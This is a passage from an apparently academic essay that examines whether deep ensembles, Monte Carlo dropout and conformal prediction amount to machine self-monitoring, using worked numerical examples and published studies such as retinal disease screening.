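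They then asked what else disagreement could be measuring. One answer comes from the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth. Lower scores are better. Suppose the photograph in the split ensemble does show a cat. The two networks that output 0.99 score almost 0, the one that output 0.5 scores 0.5, and the two that output 0.01 score 1.96 each. Their mean score is 0.88, while the averaged prediction scores 0.5. The gap of 0.38 is exactly the variance of the networks' probabilities, summed over the two possible answers, and it would be the same if the photograph showed a fox. Measured this way, disagreement is how much lower the ensemble's Brier score is than the average score of its members, and anyone can compute it without knowing the right answer.

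An ensemble and a single larger network improve on a small network for much the same images. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four small networks with one network four times as wide. The two had the same Brier score, and their image-by-image improvements over a single small network correlated at 0.81 on ordinary test images and 0.76 on a newly collected set. This seems to conflict with Ovadia and colleagues, who doubled the number of filters in their network and found no better calibration under corruption. But doubling the filters roughly quadruples the number of weights, while making a network four times as wide multiplies it by about sixteen. Ovadia and colleagues' larger network therefore still had far fewer weights than an ensemble of ten. The two studies also used different networks and different tests of unfamiliarity.

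In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) analyzed a simplified kind of network, in which the inner weights stay random and training adjusts only the last layer. They proved that if each network has more adjustable weights than there are training examples, the average of infinitely many such networks equals a single infinitely wide one. The variance among the networks is therefore the expected squared difference between one of them and the infinitely wide network, so it measures how much the prediction would change with more capacity. It equals a standard Bayesian measure of uncertainty only under a special assumption about the random inner weights, and the two differed substantially in a small example with six data points. The proof does not apply directly to ordinary neural networks, in which training adjusts every layer,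 but these showed a weaker version of the same pattern in experiments on house prices.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, offer a partial defence of deep ensembles. An ideal estimate of epistemic uncertainty would reflect how much the answer depends on which examples happened to be in the training set and on chance events during training. A deep ensemble captures only the chance events, because all its networks see the same data. To measure what this leaves out, Jain and Bates trained further ensembles on randomly reweighted versions of the data, for two sets of photographs, a set of skin lesions and a set of news articles. Uncertainty from the choice of data was 0.21 to 0.55 times as large as uncertainty from training randomness. An ordinary deep ensemble's estimate was 83 to 94 per cent of the uncertainty from training randomness. On this evidence the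 ensemble captures most of the epistemic uncertainty. However, the theory behind the ideal estimate assumes that the network can represent the true probabilities, which is doubtful for neural networks.

Both sides attribute the disagreement to the networks. Dern and colleagues trace it to the networks' limited size, and Jain and Bates to chance differences in training, which could be averaged out by training more networks without new data. This undermines the common advice to treat disagreement as a sign that more examples are needed. It also makes it harder to say that the disagreement is only about the photograph.

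Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still consider deep ensembles the gold standard, but find that some methods using a single network detect unfamiliar inputs about as well with much less computation. They call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either, depending on the kind of model and its inputs. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) treats ensembles as a strong baseline but objects that their disagreement comes only from random starting weights.

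In *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that a single probability cannot express ignorance. Instead of averaging, they prefer outputs such as a range of probabilities. This range would run from 0.01 to 0.99 for the split ensemble and shrink to 0.5 for the undecided one. They also point out that an ensemble needs more computation with every added network. In their tests on CIFAR-10, models with such outputs detected unfamiliar images better than deep ensembles did.

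### Choosing what to learn next

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggested using an ensemble's confidence to decide when to hand a case to a person. A program that does this abstains because of its uncertainty, but it does not need the disagreement figure. The undecided and split ensembles both have a confidence of 0.5, so the program would hand both photographs to a person.

Disagreement is useful when the program can choose its own training data. In query by committee, the program requests the label of the example its models disagree about most. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the load, between 0 and 1,000 kilograms, at which a type of cable snaps. The cables are identical, and each test uses one up. The program keeps five models whose breaking loads all fit the results so far and are spread evenly over the remaining range. The models are most evenly divided near the middle of that range,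 so the program tests there, and each result rules out about half of what remains. Ten tests narrow the range to about 1 kilogram. If the breaking load is near 500 kilograms, ten tests at random loads would leave a range of about 180 kilograms on average.

An engineer could do the same without an ensemble by repeatedly testing the midpoint. The ensemble helps more when the results are noisy. Suppose the cables vary, so that half hold at 500 kilograms and half snap. Once the models have seen enough tests, they will all output 0.5 at that load. A program that tests where total entropy is highest would keep testing at 500 kilograms forever, but one that tests where the models disagree most would move on, because their disagreement there is 0. According to Wimmer and colleagues, the entropy split was first proposed for choosing training examples in this way. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian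 Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) applies the split both to choosing data and to agents that learn by acting. These agents can then treat the risk from a poor model separately from the risk from chance.

It is less certain that disagreement between deep networks is a good guide to the most useful data. Abe and colleagues advise caution, and Dern and colleagues doubt that it will balance exploring new options and exploiting known ones well. If two networks differ only because of their random starts, the program may request a label that a larger network would not have needed. However, the strong form of behavioural control requires only that the system seek information because of its estimate, so a program that chooses data badly can still meet it.

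### New inputs and new tasks

The results for a deep ensemble on three of the criteria depend heavily on whether anything uses the disagreement:

| Criterion | Ensemble alone | Ensemble that chooses its training data |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility, weak | Pass | Pass |
| Flexibility, strong | Fail | Pass |
| Transfer, weak | Pass | Pass |
| Transfer, strong | Fail | Fail |
| Behavioural control, weak | Fail | Pass |
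| Behavioural control, strong | Fail | Fail on its own output, pass on its choice of data |

The bare ensemble fails even the weak test of behavioural control, which the plain Kalman filter passed. The filter's gain formula takes the variance as an input, but an ensemble computes its average directly from the networks' outputs, without using any measure of how much they contradict each other. Contradictory outputs do pull the average towards 0.5, much as a noisier signal automatically counts for less when the brain combines sight and touch.

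An ensemble that chooses its training data also has the strong form of flexibility, for the same reason as the adaptive filter. Each new label changes the weights from which the program computes its next disagreement figure, without an engineer's intervention. A bare ensemble keeps the same weights and formula once training ends.

Transfer to new inputs differs from transfer to new tasks. Corrupted photographs are new inputs to the same task, and ensembles' uncertainty estimates remain informative on them. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also kept the task the same when they showed letters to networks trained on digits. The networks still had to choose among ten digits, so the useful response was to spread the probability among them. Naming the letters would have been a new task, for which the ensemble has no outputs.

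Disagreement in an ensemble trained on digits is not on the same scale as disagreement in one trained on news articles, even if both are measured in bits. The largest possible disagreement is 1 bit for a question with two answers, and about 2.3 bits for five networks and ten answers. Even when the maximum is the same, half a bit may occur with frequent errors on one task and rare errors on the other.

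### Whether the disagreement is about the networks

The filter's variance could describe either the boat's possible positions or the filter's error, and the arithmetic didn't favour either reading. The case for reading the disagreement figure as being about the system seems stronger, because it is calculated from the networks' own outputs. It also meets Proust's condition of causal contiguity, since computing it for a photograph requires first running the networks on that photograph.

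The obvious reply is that the formula only compares several guesses about the world. A person who asks five friends whether a shop is open, and gets two firm yeses, two firm noes and a shrug, learns that the shop's hours are hard to guess, which is a fact about the shop. The formula is computed from the networks' outputs, but that does not settle whether it is about the networks, since the average is computed from the same five outputs and is about the cat.

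An average output of 0.99 is a bad estimate if the photograph shows a fox, but a disagreement of 0.74 bits is correct whichever animal it shows, provided the outputs really do differ by that much. Similarly, the five friends' answers are divided whether or not the shop is open. Shea's test for metarepresentation is whether the correctness of a signal depends on what another representation represents, and the disagreement figure meets this test. Suppose an engineer has mislabelled one network, so that its output of 0.99 actually means "not a cat". The formula would still return 0.74 bits, but this would be a mistake, because the network really agrees with the two that output 0.01, and the true disagreement is 0.62 bits.

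Disagreement can be both evidence about the world, as the reply says, and a fact about opinions. Figdor could still classify the figure as an evaluation of the outputs and deny that it represents them. In the bare ensemble no process uses the figure, so on the account of Shea and colleagues it is information but not yet a representation. It is therefore disputed whether the bare ensemble has the weak form of metarepresentation. Only Figdor's objection applies to the program that chooses its own data, so that program has the strongest claim to the weak form of any system discussed so far.

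Machine-learning papers confusingly call some of these estimates "second-order". Wimmer and colleagues, for example, use the term for a probability distribution over probabilities. Such a distribution can express uncertainty about how biased a coin is, and it need not concern any state of the person or program that holds it.

### Whose uncertainty it is

The comparison with five friends raises a harder problem, because someone who polls their friends learns about other people's minds. Four of the five networks in the split ensemble are almost certain of their answers. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) argues that a system that holds a single probability distribution treats it as exactly right, so its epistemic uncertainty is 0. This applies to every network in the ensemble, yet the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty is supposed to be 0.74 bits.

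One solution is to treat the networks as hypotheses instead of opinions. There is then one learner, whose training data leave several hypotheses open, and the ensemble is a sample of those hypotheses. The uncertainty belongs to the learner, just as a detective with five theories of a crime is one uncertain person. This works well if the networks are samples from the range of hypotheses that the data support. Abe and colleagues conclude that ensembles should not be interpreted this way, because exact Bayesian inference produces more disagreement on unfamiliar data, even after allowing for the uncertainty within each hypothesis, and the ensembles did not.

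Another solution is to attribute the uncertainty to the ensemble as a group. A jury can be undecided even when every juror has made up their mind, because the jurors disagree and cannot return a verdict. Rosa's worry about when a whole inherits the uncertainty of its parts does not apply to a split ensemble, whose uncertainty arises from how the parts differ. Rosa's account supports attributing uncertainty to the group if the state functions as uncertainty in the whole system. The cable program meets this condition because disagreement between its models makes it run another test. An ensemble that only prints a figure does not meet it, and the figure is then closer to the spread of readings from five thermometers, none of which is uncertain about the temperature.

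If the uncertainty belongs to the group, the group is a very loose one, because its networks never exchange information. The formula would work just as well if it included the outputs of a sixth network from another laboratory, or if all five networks belonged to someone else. The ensemble therefore has no way of learning about its own states that would not work equally well for another system's, and Stoljar wanted the definition of introspection to require such a way. The ensemble also fails the strong form of metarepresentation, because nothing in the program marks the outputs it compares as its own.

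## Monte Carlo dropout: uncertainty from randomly disabled units

A deep ensemble needs several separately trained networks, and when they disagree it is hard to say which system is uncertain. Monte Carlo dropout gets a spread of answers from a single network by running it many times with a different random set of units switched off each time.

### Leaving dropout on

A neural network passes signals through layers of units, each of which adds up weighted inputs and sends on a result. Dropout began as a training technique that sets the outputs of randomly chosen units to zero at each training step, so the network cannot come to depend on a particular combination of units that happens to fit the training examples. After training, engineers normally switch dropout off and use the whole network.

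Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on:

1. Run the input through the trained network with a random selection of units disabled, and record the output.
2. Repeat this many times, with a new random selection each time.
3. Use the average output as the prediction.
4. Use the variance of the outputs as the uncertainty. If the prediction is a number, add a constant for the noise in the data.

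Monte Carlo dropout requires no further training if the network already uses dropout. Gal and Ghahramani ran the network 1,000 times per input to draw smooth graphs, but found that ten runs gave a reasonable estimate. In one demonstration, they gave a network trained on handwritten digits twelve images of a 1, each rotated further than the last. It classified the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the rest as 7. For the images in the middle, the probability of the chosen digit could vary over almost the whole range from 0 to 1 across 100 runs, so a high probability in any one run meant little.

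### What the link to Bayesian inference assumes

A Bayesian network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. Training updates a prior distribution into a posterior distribution, and the network averages its predictions over the posterior. Nobody can calculate the exact posterior for a large network. A common shortcut, variational inference, searches a family of simpler distributions for the one closest to the posterior.

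Gal and Ghahramani chose a family of weight distributions in which each unit's weights have a fixed probability of all being zero and otherwise keep their learned values. They showed that ordinary dropout training approximately searches this family for the distribution closest to the posterior. Each run with randomly disabled units therefore uses weights drawn from this approximate posterior, and the variance across runs estimates the model's uncertainty. The model they approximated is a deep Gaussian process, which assigns probabilities directly to functions.

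The result assumes dropout before every layer of weights and a penalty on large weights, known as weight decay. The strength of the penalty, λ, has to fit the rest of the model:

τ = p l² / (2Nλ)

Here p is the probability of keeping a unit, N is the number of training examples, and l is a length-scale that expresses how smooth the engineer expects the answer to be. The precision, τ, is the inverse of the noise variance in the data, and 1/τ is the constant in step 4. According to the review *Bayesian Learning in Structural Dynamics* (2025), the prior must also satisfy a "KL condition", which makes the dropout objective match the variational one. Even when all this holds, the theory implies only that training looks for the best member of the family, which may still approximate the true posterior poorly.

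### One unit with a random switch

Consider a network with a single unit. Its input is x, its weight is w, and a random switch d is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. Dividing by q keeps the average signal the same, so the output is w·x·d/q. The average output is w·x, and the variance is

(w·x/q)² q(1 − q) = (w·x)² (1 − q)/q.

Suppose that x is always 1, the training labels average 10, and q is 0.8. Training sets w to 8, because the output is then 10 whenever the unit is on. When the unit is off, the output is 0, so the outputs average 8 with a standard deviation of 4.

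The formula contains the weight, the input and the keep probability, but not the amount of data. Ten labels that average 10 give a standard deviation of 4, and so do ten million. If individual labels vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 2, the uncertainty about that value should be about 0.6 after ten labels and 0.0006 after ten million.

Ian Osband of Google DeepMind objected in a 2016 workshop paper that the variance across runs reflects a noise level the engineer set by choosing q, when it should reflect what the network has yet to learn. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proved a version of this for networks of any design. Repeating every training example many times leaves the distribution of dropout outputs unchanged, so an agent that relies on it is as uncertain after seeing its data a thousand times as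 after seeing it once. They admit that the case is "somewhat contrived", since new data are rarely exact copies of old data.

Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, corrected and extended Osband's analysis. They trained one-layer networks of 500 units on 3,200 labels that averaged 10, with a standard deviation of either 1 or 10. In theory, the variance of the predictions should be 0.05 with a fifth of the units disabled and 0.20 with half disabled, regardless of label noise. The measured variances were 0.058 and 0.076 with a fifth disabled, and 0.214 and 0.249 with half disabled. The true uncertainty about the average, expressed as a variance, is a hundred times larger for the noisier labels.

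The variance also grows with the square of the predicted value. A one-layer network of this kind would have a standard deviation about 15 times as large if it predicted room temperature in kelvin rather than in degrees Celsius.

An experiment by Gal and Ghahramani suggests a practical drawback of this. A simulated agent collected rewards in a small world, choosing every action from a single run with dropout on, which led it to try options whose value was uncertain. It reached an average reward of 1 within 25 batches of training, while an agent that explored at random took 175. After about 1,000 batches it stopped improving because it was still making random moves.

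### Replies to Osband

One reply is to fit the dropout rate to the data. Gal, Hron and Kendall accept in *Concrete Dropout* that a fixed rate is a defect. With a fixed rate of 0.2 (q = 0.8), the one-unit network's standard deviation is always half its average output, so the network can become less uncertain only by predicting a smaller number. If the rate fell from 0.2 to 0.01 as data accumulated, the standard deviation would fall from 4 to about 1.

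Their method learns the dropout rate during training. One term in the objective, which weakens as data accumulate, pushes the rate towards 0.5. The other pushes it towards 0, because disabling units causes errors. On simulated data, the learned rates fell from near 0.5 with 10 examples to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and they varied less across runs. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, proves that in linear regression the best rate with unlimited data is 0, which is appropriate because no uncertainty from limited data remains.

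Learning the dropout rate does not always work. In one example from the same chapter, the objective favoured a rate of 0.5, although the network predicted new data better without dropout. Osband and colleagues add that nothing guarantees how fast the variance shrinks or how far it ends up from the exact Bayesian answer.

A weaker reply appeals to weight decay. The formula for τ requires the penalty to shrink as examples accumulate, so copying the training set would change the result. But in the one-unit network, this change raises the standard deviation when it should lower it. With a penalty of 0.25w² added to the average squared error, w settles at 6.7 and the standard deviation is 3.3. As the penalty approaches zero, the standard deviation rises to 4. In Gal's account, weight decay is adjusted for noise in the data and the dropout rate for ignorance.

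Another part of the objection is weaker for larger networks. The squared error that dropout training minimises is the squared error of the average output plus the variance across runs, so training penalises variance on inputs like the training examples but not elsewhere. A single unit cannot reduce the variance without making the average output less accurate, but a network with many units can have several of them compute the same thing, so that disabling one changes the output little. The output may then vary little on familiar inputs and a lot on unfamiliar ones.

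Gal and Ghahramani found this pattern in a network trained on carbon dioxide measurements from Hawaii. Beyond the last measurement, the variance kept growing if the units' response could rise without limit, and stayed bounded if the response levelled off. Verdoja and Kyrki also suggest using dropout only in the inner layers, so that later layers can counteract the variance's dependence on the size of the output. Osband's point about the amount of data still holds, so we shouldn't expect the variance to be calibrated without tuning. But sensitivity requires only that the variance be higher where the errors are, and a large network can achieve that with a fixed dropout rate.

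### Whether the method is Bayesian

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, call the method "essentially non-Bayesian". They fitted a model with ten weights. Dropout can keep or disable each one, which allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. None of these matched the true weights, so the supposed posterior gave the true model a probability of 0. The same objection would apply to any finite sample of hypotheses, including a deep ensemble.

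Their more serious criticism is that every combination is the learned set of weights with some entries replaced by 0, so the approximate posterior has many separate peaks even when the true posterior has one. These peaks come from the design of dropout and carry no information about which other weights would fit the data. Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest treating dropout as a different model, with a prior under which many weights are 0. In that model the data change the weights but never the probabilities of the switches, which is Osband's objection in Bayesian terms.

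Gal comes close to this reading in his thesis. He derives an approximate posterior for a prior under which weights can be exactly 0, and finds that the result resembles dropout, except that the probability of disabling a unit depends on the data.

### Tests since 2025

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, trained small networks on 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from a known curve, leaving out the middle of the range. Two standard Bayesian methods gave higher uncertainty in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while the dropout variance stayed nearly constant throughout. Combining networks trained from different random starts made the uncertainty rise where data were missing, but that amounts to building an ensemble. The researchers advise caution with Monte Carlo dropout but do not reject it outright.

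This conflicts with what Gal and Ghahramani found on the Hawaiian data. Network size may partly explain the difference, because Djupskås and colleagues used 32 units per layer in this test, while Gal and Ghahramani used 1,024. *Deep Insights* reports that larger networks tend to give more uncertainty far from the data. However, Djupskås and colleagues also found constant variance in a second test, which used 124 units per layer and 10,000 training points.

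Other comparisons of dropout and ensembles also disagree. *VOLTA* (2026) summarises earlier work in which ensembles beat dropout on unfamiliar inputs and better separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), which predicts how a car's bumper beam deforms, an ensemble of ten networks made better predictions than one network with learned dropout rates. But the ensemble's intervals contained the true value less than half as often as they should have, while the dropout intervals achieved full coverage with a tenth as much training. Very wide intervals would also achieve full coverage, and the test involved only one component with two adjustable dimensions.

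Monte Carlo dropout remains in use despite doubts about its quality. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) calls it a standard baseline that often understates epistemic uncertainty and is sensitive to the dropout rate. The software library *probly* (2026) includes it in its benchmark, with 100 runs and half the units disabled. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026) relies mainly on dropout to estimate uncertainty about brain tumours and adds ensembles as a check.

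### Shaking a bridge

A Kalman filter computes its variance from settings, and an ensemble compares the outputs of separate networks. Monte Carlo dropout measures how much a network's answer changes when the network's own processing is disturbed. Engineers do something similar when they shake a bridge with a machine and measure how far the deck moves, but people don't describe the bridge as monitoring itself.

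One reason the bridge has no metacognition is that the engineers do the testing. Suppose they leave the shaker in place, add a sensor and connect both to a barrier that closes the road when the bridge moves too much. The bridge and its equipment now run their own tests, but they still have no metacognition, because they have no cognitive processes to monitor. In a neural network, the process being tested is the one that produces the answer, so this second reason does not apply.

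In any single run, the network has no access to the other runs. A sampling routine disables the units, stores the outputs and computes their variance, so the candidate for self-monitoring is the network together with the routine. Like the ensemble, this combination meets Proust's condition of causal contiguity. Under her condition on function, dropout could count as monitoring only during testing, when disabling units serves to gain information about the answer, because during training it serves to prevent overfitting.

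Monte Carlo dropout also comes closer than an ensemble to the distinctive process that Stoljar requires for introspection, because it needs access to the units inside the network. The ensemble's disagreement formula works on any collection of outputs. But an engineer could run the same dropout routine on a copy of someone else's network.

The standard deviation from Monte Carlo dropout depends partly on how much randomness the routine adds, just as a deck's movement depends on how hard engineers shake it. Engineers allow for the shaking when they interpret the movement. In the one-unit network, the standard deviation is the size of the average output, |w·x|, multiplied by √((1 − q)/q), which depends only on the dropout rate. Dividing by this second factor to correct for dropout leaves only the size of the output, which doesn't indicate whether the output is right. In a large network the standard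 deviation can be informative, but someone still has to establish how it relates to error. Proust's account of the brain includes a mechanism that learns this relation from past outcomes, and the dropout routine has no such mechanism.

A network with its dropout routine monitors how stable its answers are, which is self-monitoring in a minimal sense. Showing that it also monitors how reliable they are would require evidence that the unstable answers are the wrong ones.

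### Sending uncertain retinal images to a doctor

Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, looked for such evidence in images of the retina. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, which doctors can often prevent if they catch the damage early. They trained networks on 35,126 images that clinicians had graded from healthy to severely diseased, and tested them on 53,576 others. Each network estimated the probability of disease repeatedly, with a random fifth of the units disabled after each convolutional layer, and the standard deviation of these estimates served as the uncertainty.

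They then sorted the test images by uncertainty, set aside the most uncertain and scored the networks on the rest. Setting aside 20 per cent raised accuracy from about 87 to at least 90 per cent, while setting aside a random 20 per cent made no difference. In every 100 images, the network made about 13 mistakes, roughly 5 of them among the 20 set aside. Selecting images by variance therefore caught about twice as many mistakes as random selection would, but about 8 of the 13 remained among the automatic diagnoses.

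The next table gives the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one. Messidor is a separate collection of 1,200 images that the researchers did not use for training.

| Test images and task | No images set aside | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main set, mild disease or worse | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| Main set, moderate disease or worse | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
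| Messidor, mild disease or worse | 0.936 | 0.948 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
| Messidor, moderate disease or worse | 0.955 | 0.965 | 0.973 | 0.978 |

When the researchers used the ordinary output, with dropout off, to choose which images to set aside, the gains were smaller than with repeated runs, and for mild disease the choice was worse than random until they had set aside about 30 per cent. The entropy of the averaged output worked about as well as the standard deviation, so a referral system needs the repeated runs but not a separate measure of their spread.

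Some of the uncertainty matched difficulties a doctor would recognise. When the researchers set aside images with a standard deviation above 0.2, nearly 20 per cent of those images came from patients whose two eyes had different diagnoses, compared with about 8 per cent of the images they kept. Everyday photographs of other things were harder to detect because the networks' uncertainty about them overlapped heavily with their uncertainty about retinas. A separate program trained to recognise familiar images did better.

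The researchers in this study sorted the images afterwards without referring any patients. No doctor read the images they set aside, so the figures do not show how accurate a doctor and the network would be together. In a clinic, software would run the network and send the image to a doctor if the standard deviation exceeded a threshold that people had chosen. The network would produce the same outputs if the software ignored the uncertainty.

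### Results on the four criteria

The embedded system here is the network, its sampling routine and the clinic's referral software, but not the doctor who receives the images.

| Criterion | Network and sampling routine | With referral software |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility, weak | Pass | Pass |
| Flexibility, strong | Fail | Fail |
| Transfer, weak | Pass in some networks only | Pass on the retinal images |
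| Transfer, strong | Fail | Fail |
| Metarepresentation, weak | Disputed | Disputed |
| Metarepresentation, strong | Fail | Fail |
| Behavioural control, weak | Fail | Pass |
| Behavioural control, strong | Fail | Pass |

The system fails the strong test of flexibility because people set both the dropout rate and the threshold. An agent that kept learning its dropout rate while it gathered data would pass, as the adaptive Kalman filter does.

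Weak transfer depends on the network. The retinal networks passed when they were applied to a new collection of images, but the small networks of Djupskås and colleagues showed no more uncertainty where they had no training data. Strong transfer fails because each network has one task and the variance can depend on the size of the predicted value.

Like the deep ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout meets Shea's test for weak metarepresentation but remains open to Figdor's objection. It avoids the ensemble's problem of whose uncertainty is being estimated, because its runs share one set of weights and changing a weight can alter all of them. But nothing in the program marks the outputs as the program's own.

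The referral software makes the whole system abstain because of its uncertainty, so the system passes the strong test of behavioural control. Gal and Ghahramani's exploring agent fails both tests of behavioural control. It makes only one run before each action and never computes a variance, so it has no uncertainty estimate that could cause its behaviour. It does try uncertain options more often, as a system that passed would, so to an observer it would seem to seek information because it is unsure.

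## Conformal prediction: sets with a guaranteed error rate

The spread of a network's answers under dropout is useful only once someone has measured how the size of the spread relates to the size of the error. Conformal prediction does this for any model and any measure of uncertainty. It compares some of the model's past answers with the truth, then outputs sets of answers that contain the right one at a rate the user chooses in advance, such as 90 per cent. Vladimir Vovk, Alex Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the theory in a 2005 book. A Kalman filter's variance is correct only if the engineer's noise settings are, but a conformal set keeps its error rate even if the model is bad, whatever the shape of the noise. However, the guarantee covers less than it appears to.

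### From past errors to a range of answers

Suppose a program predicts how many minutes a bus trip will take, and the operator wants a range that misses the true time on only one trip in ten. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most widely used version, split conformal prediction, in four steps:

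1. Choose a score that is higher the worse an answer fits the model's prediction. For the bus, this can be the gap in minutes between a possible trip time and the predicted one.
2. Collect *n* cases that the model did not see in training (the calibration set) and compute the score of the true answer in each.
3. Sort these scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the chosen error rate. This is the threshold.
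4. For a new case, output every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 19 calibration trips and an error rate of 10 per cent, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18. Suppose the program's 19 errors, in minutes, were 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.5, 1.7, 1.9, 2.2, 2.4, 2.8, 3.1, 3.7, 4.5, 6.0 and 11.0. The 18th smallest is 6.0, so a prediction of 30 minutes becomes a range from 24 to 36.

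A classifier needs a different score, usually 1 minus the probability it gives to a label. If the threshold is 0.8, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.2. The set for a photograph is {fox, cat} if the classifier gives it 0.70 for fox, 0.25 for cat and 0.05 for dog, and {fox} if the classifier gives it 0.95 for fox.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof ranks the new trip's error together with the 19 calibration errors. If nothing sets the new trip apart from the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. The range contains the true time whenever the new error is among the 18 smallest, and the chance of that is 18/20, or 90 per cent. The proof does not depend on how the program makes its predictions.

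The argument relies on exchangeability. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) calls a list of variables exchangeable if, for any collection of values, every ordering is equally likely. Trips drawn independently from the same pool are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, although each card dealt changes the odds for the rest. Bus trips stop being exchangeable if roadworks begin after calibration.

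The guarantee holds even with a small calibration set, but the result can be useless. With eight trips, the formula gives position nine, which does not exist, so the threshold is infinite and the range covers every possible time. The 90 per cent is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. For 19 trips, the formula Angelopoulos and Bates give for this variation implies that about one calibration set in twelve produces ranges that are right less than 80 per cent of the time. With 1,000 trips, the rate is typically between 88 and 92 per cent.

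### Usual error and present error

The guarantee is also an average over cases. The bus program adds and subtracts 6 minutes on every trip, whether at midnight or in the rush hour. Suppose 90 per cent of trips are off-peak and always fall within the range, while rush-hour trips never do. The ranges are then right 90 per cent of the time, as the guarantee requires, but useless to rush-hour travellers. The range is calibrated but not sensitive, because the 6 minutes describe the program's usual error and carry no information about its error on the present trip.

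The guarantee holds even for a useless model. Angelopoulos and Bates consider the case where the scores are random noise. A digit classifier with such scores would include each of the ten digits in about 90 per cent of its sets, so the sets would have nine digits on average and contain the right one 90 per cent of the time.

Shafer and Vovk point out that when there are only two possible labels, a 95 per cent method can output both, which is certain to be right, or neither, which is certain to be wrong. The 95 per cent describes the method before anyone has seen the data, so it may be the wrong figure for a particular set. They compare it with an offer to bet at 19 to 1, which a sensible person might withdraw on seeing the set. Psychologists use "confidence" to mean the probability that a particular answer is correct, whereas a conformal predictor supplies something closer to a track record.

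No useful method can guarantee 90 per cent coverage on each individual trip for every possible distribution of the data. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates a proof of this by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman. If a method guarantees its coverage at every input, for every distribution, then its ranges have infinite expected length at almost every input, except those that have some chance of recurring exactly. Unless we assume that similar inputs behave similarly, the outcome could change suddenly at exactly the input in question.

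In an example from Barber and colleagues, a doctor tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, and the ranges are right 95 per cent of the time overall but could be wrong for every patient under 25. The researchers also tried requiring 95 per cent accuracy within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the patients, which is weaker than requiring it for each patient. A crude solution is to give everyone a 99.5 per cent range, because even if all the misses fell in a single tenth of the patients, they would amount to only 5 per cent of that group. Such ranges are extremely wide, and the paper proves that no method can do essentially better. The requirement is easier to meet if it covers only groups of similar patients. Statisticians are still working on partial remedies, as *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) describes.

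### Ranges that vary with the input

A practical remedy is to divide the error by an estimate of how uncertain the model is about each input. The score becomes

s = |true answer − prediction| / u,

where *u* can be the spread of an ensemble's predictions, the standard deviation across dropout runs or the output of a second model trained to predict the error. Suppose five networks predict the bus times, with a spread of 1 minute off-peak and 4 minutes in the rush hour, and calibration gives a threshold of 2.5. The range is then 2.5 minutes either side off-peak and 10 minutes either side in the rush hour. For classifiers, Angelopoulos and Bates describe a score that adds up the probabilities of the labels from the most likely downwards until it reaches the true one. The simpler score gives smaller sets on average, but its sets miss the truth too often on hard groups of cases and not often enough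 on easy ones.

Calibration supplies part of what dropout lacked, a way to learn from past outcomes how a signal relates to error. But it learns only a single multiplier for every *u*, so it cannot change which inputs are rated more uncertain than others, and all the sensitivity has to come from *u*. If the networks agree closely on trips where they are all wrong, the ranges for those trips will be narrow and wrong, and the ranges elsewhere will be wide enough to make up the average coverage.

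Whether a conformal predictor meets the weak form of transfer therefore depends on the score. With plain errors, the width of the range never varies, so the predictor fails for the same reason as the thermometer that prints the same accuracy beside every reading. It succeeds on new trips of the same kind if the score uses an informative *u*.

Conformal prediction does not provide the common scale that the strong form requires, even though 90 per cent means the same thing for bus trips as for birds. Each task needs its own set of labelled cases for calibration, because a threshold from one task gives no guarantee on another. Even after separate calibration, the rates are equal only on average. A set containing a single bird and a set containing a single sum may still be wrong at quite different rates, so a program that could check only one of them would have no good basis for choosing.

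### When the past stops resembling the present

Exchangeability fails whenever conditions change, and the error rate can then drift a long way from its target without any sign of this in the ranges. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, propose a correction for cases in which the truth becomes known after each prediction. Their method keeps a working error rate, αₜ, and uses it instead of α to choose the threshold. After each prediction it makes one update:

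αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − miss),

where *miss* is 1 if the true answer fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside, and γ is a step size. With a target of 10 per cent and a step size of 0.01, the working rate falls by 0.009 after a miss and rises by 0.001 after a hit. A lower working rate means a higher threshold and a wider range. One miss cancels nine hits, so the rate holds steady when exactly one prediction in ten misses. Five misses in a row would take it from 0.10 to 0.055, which moves the threshold from the 90th percentile of past scores to between the 94th and 95th.

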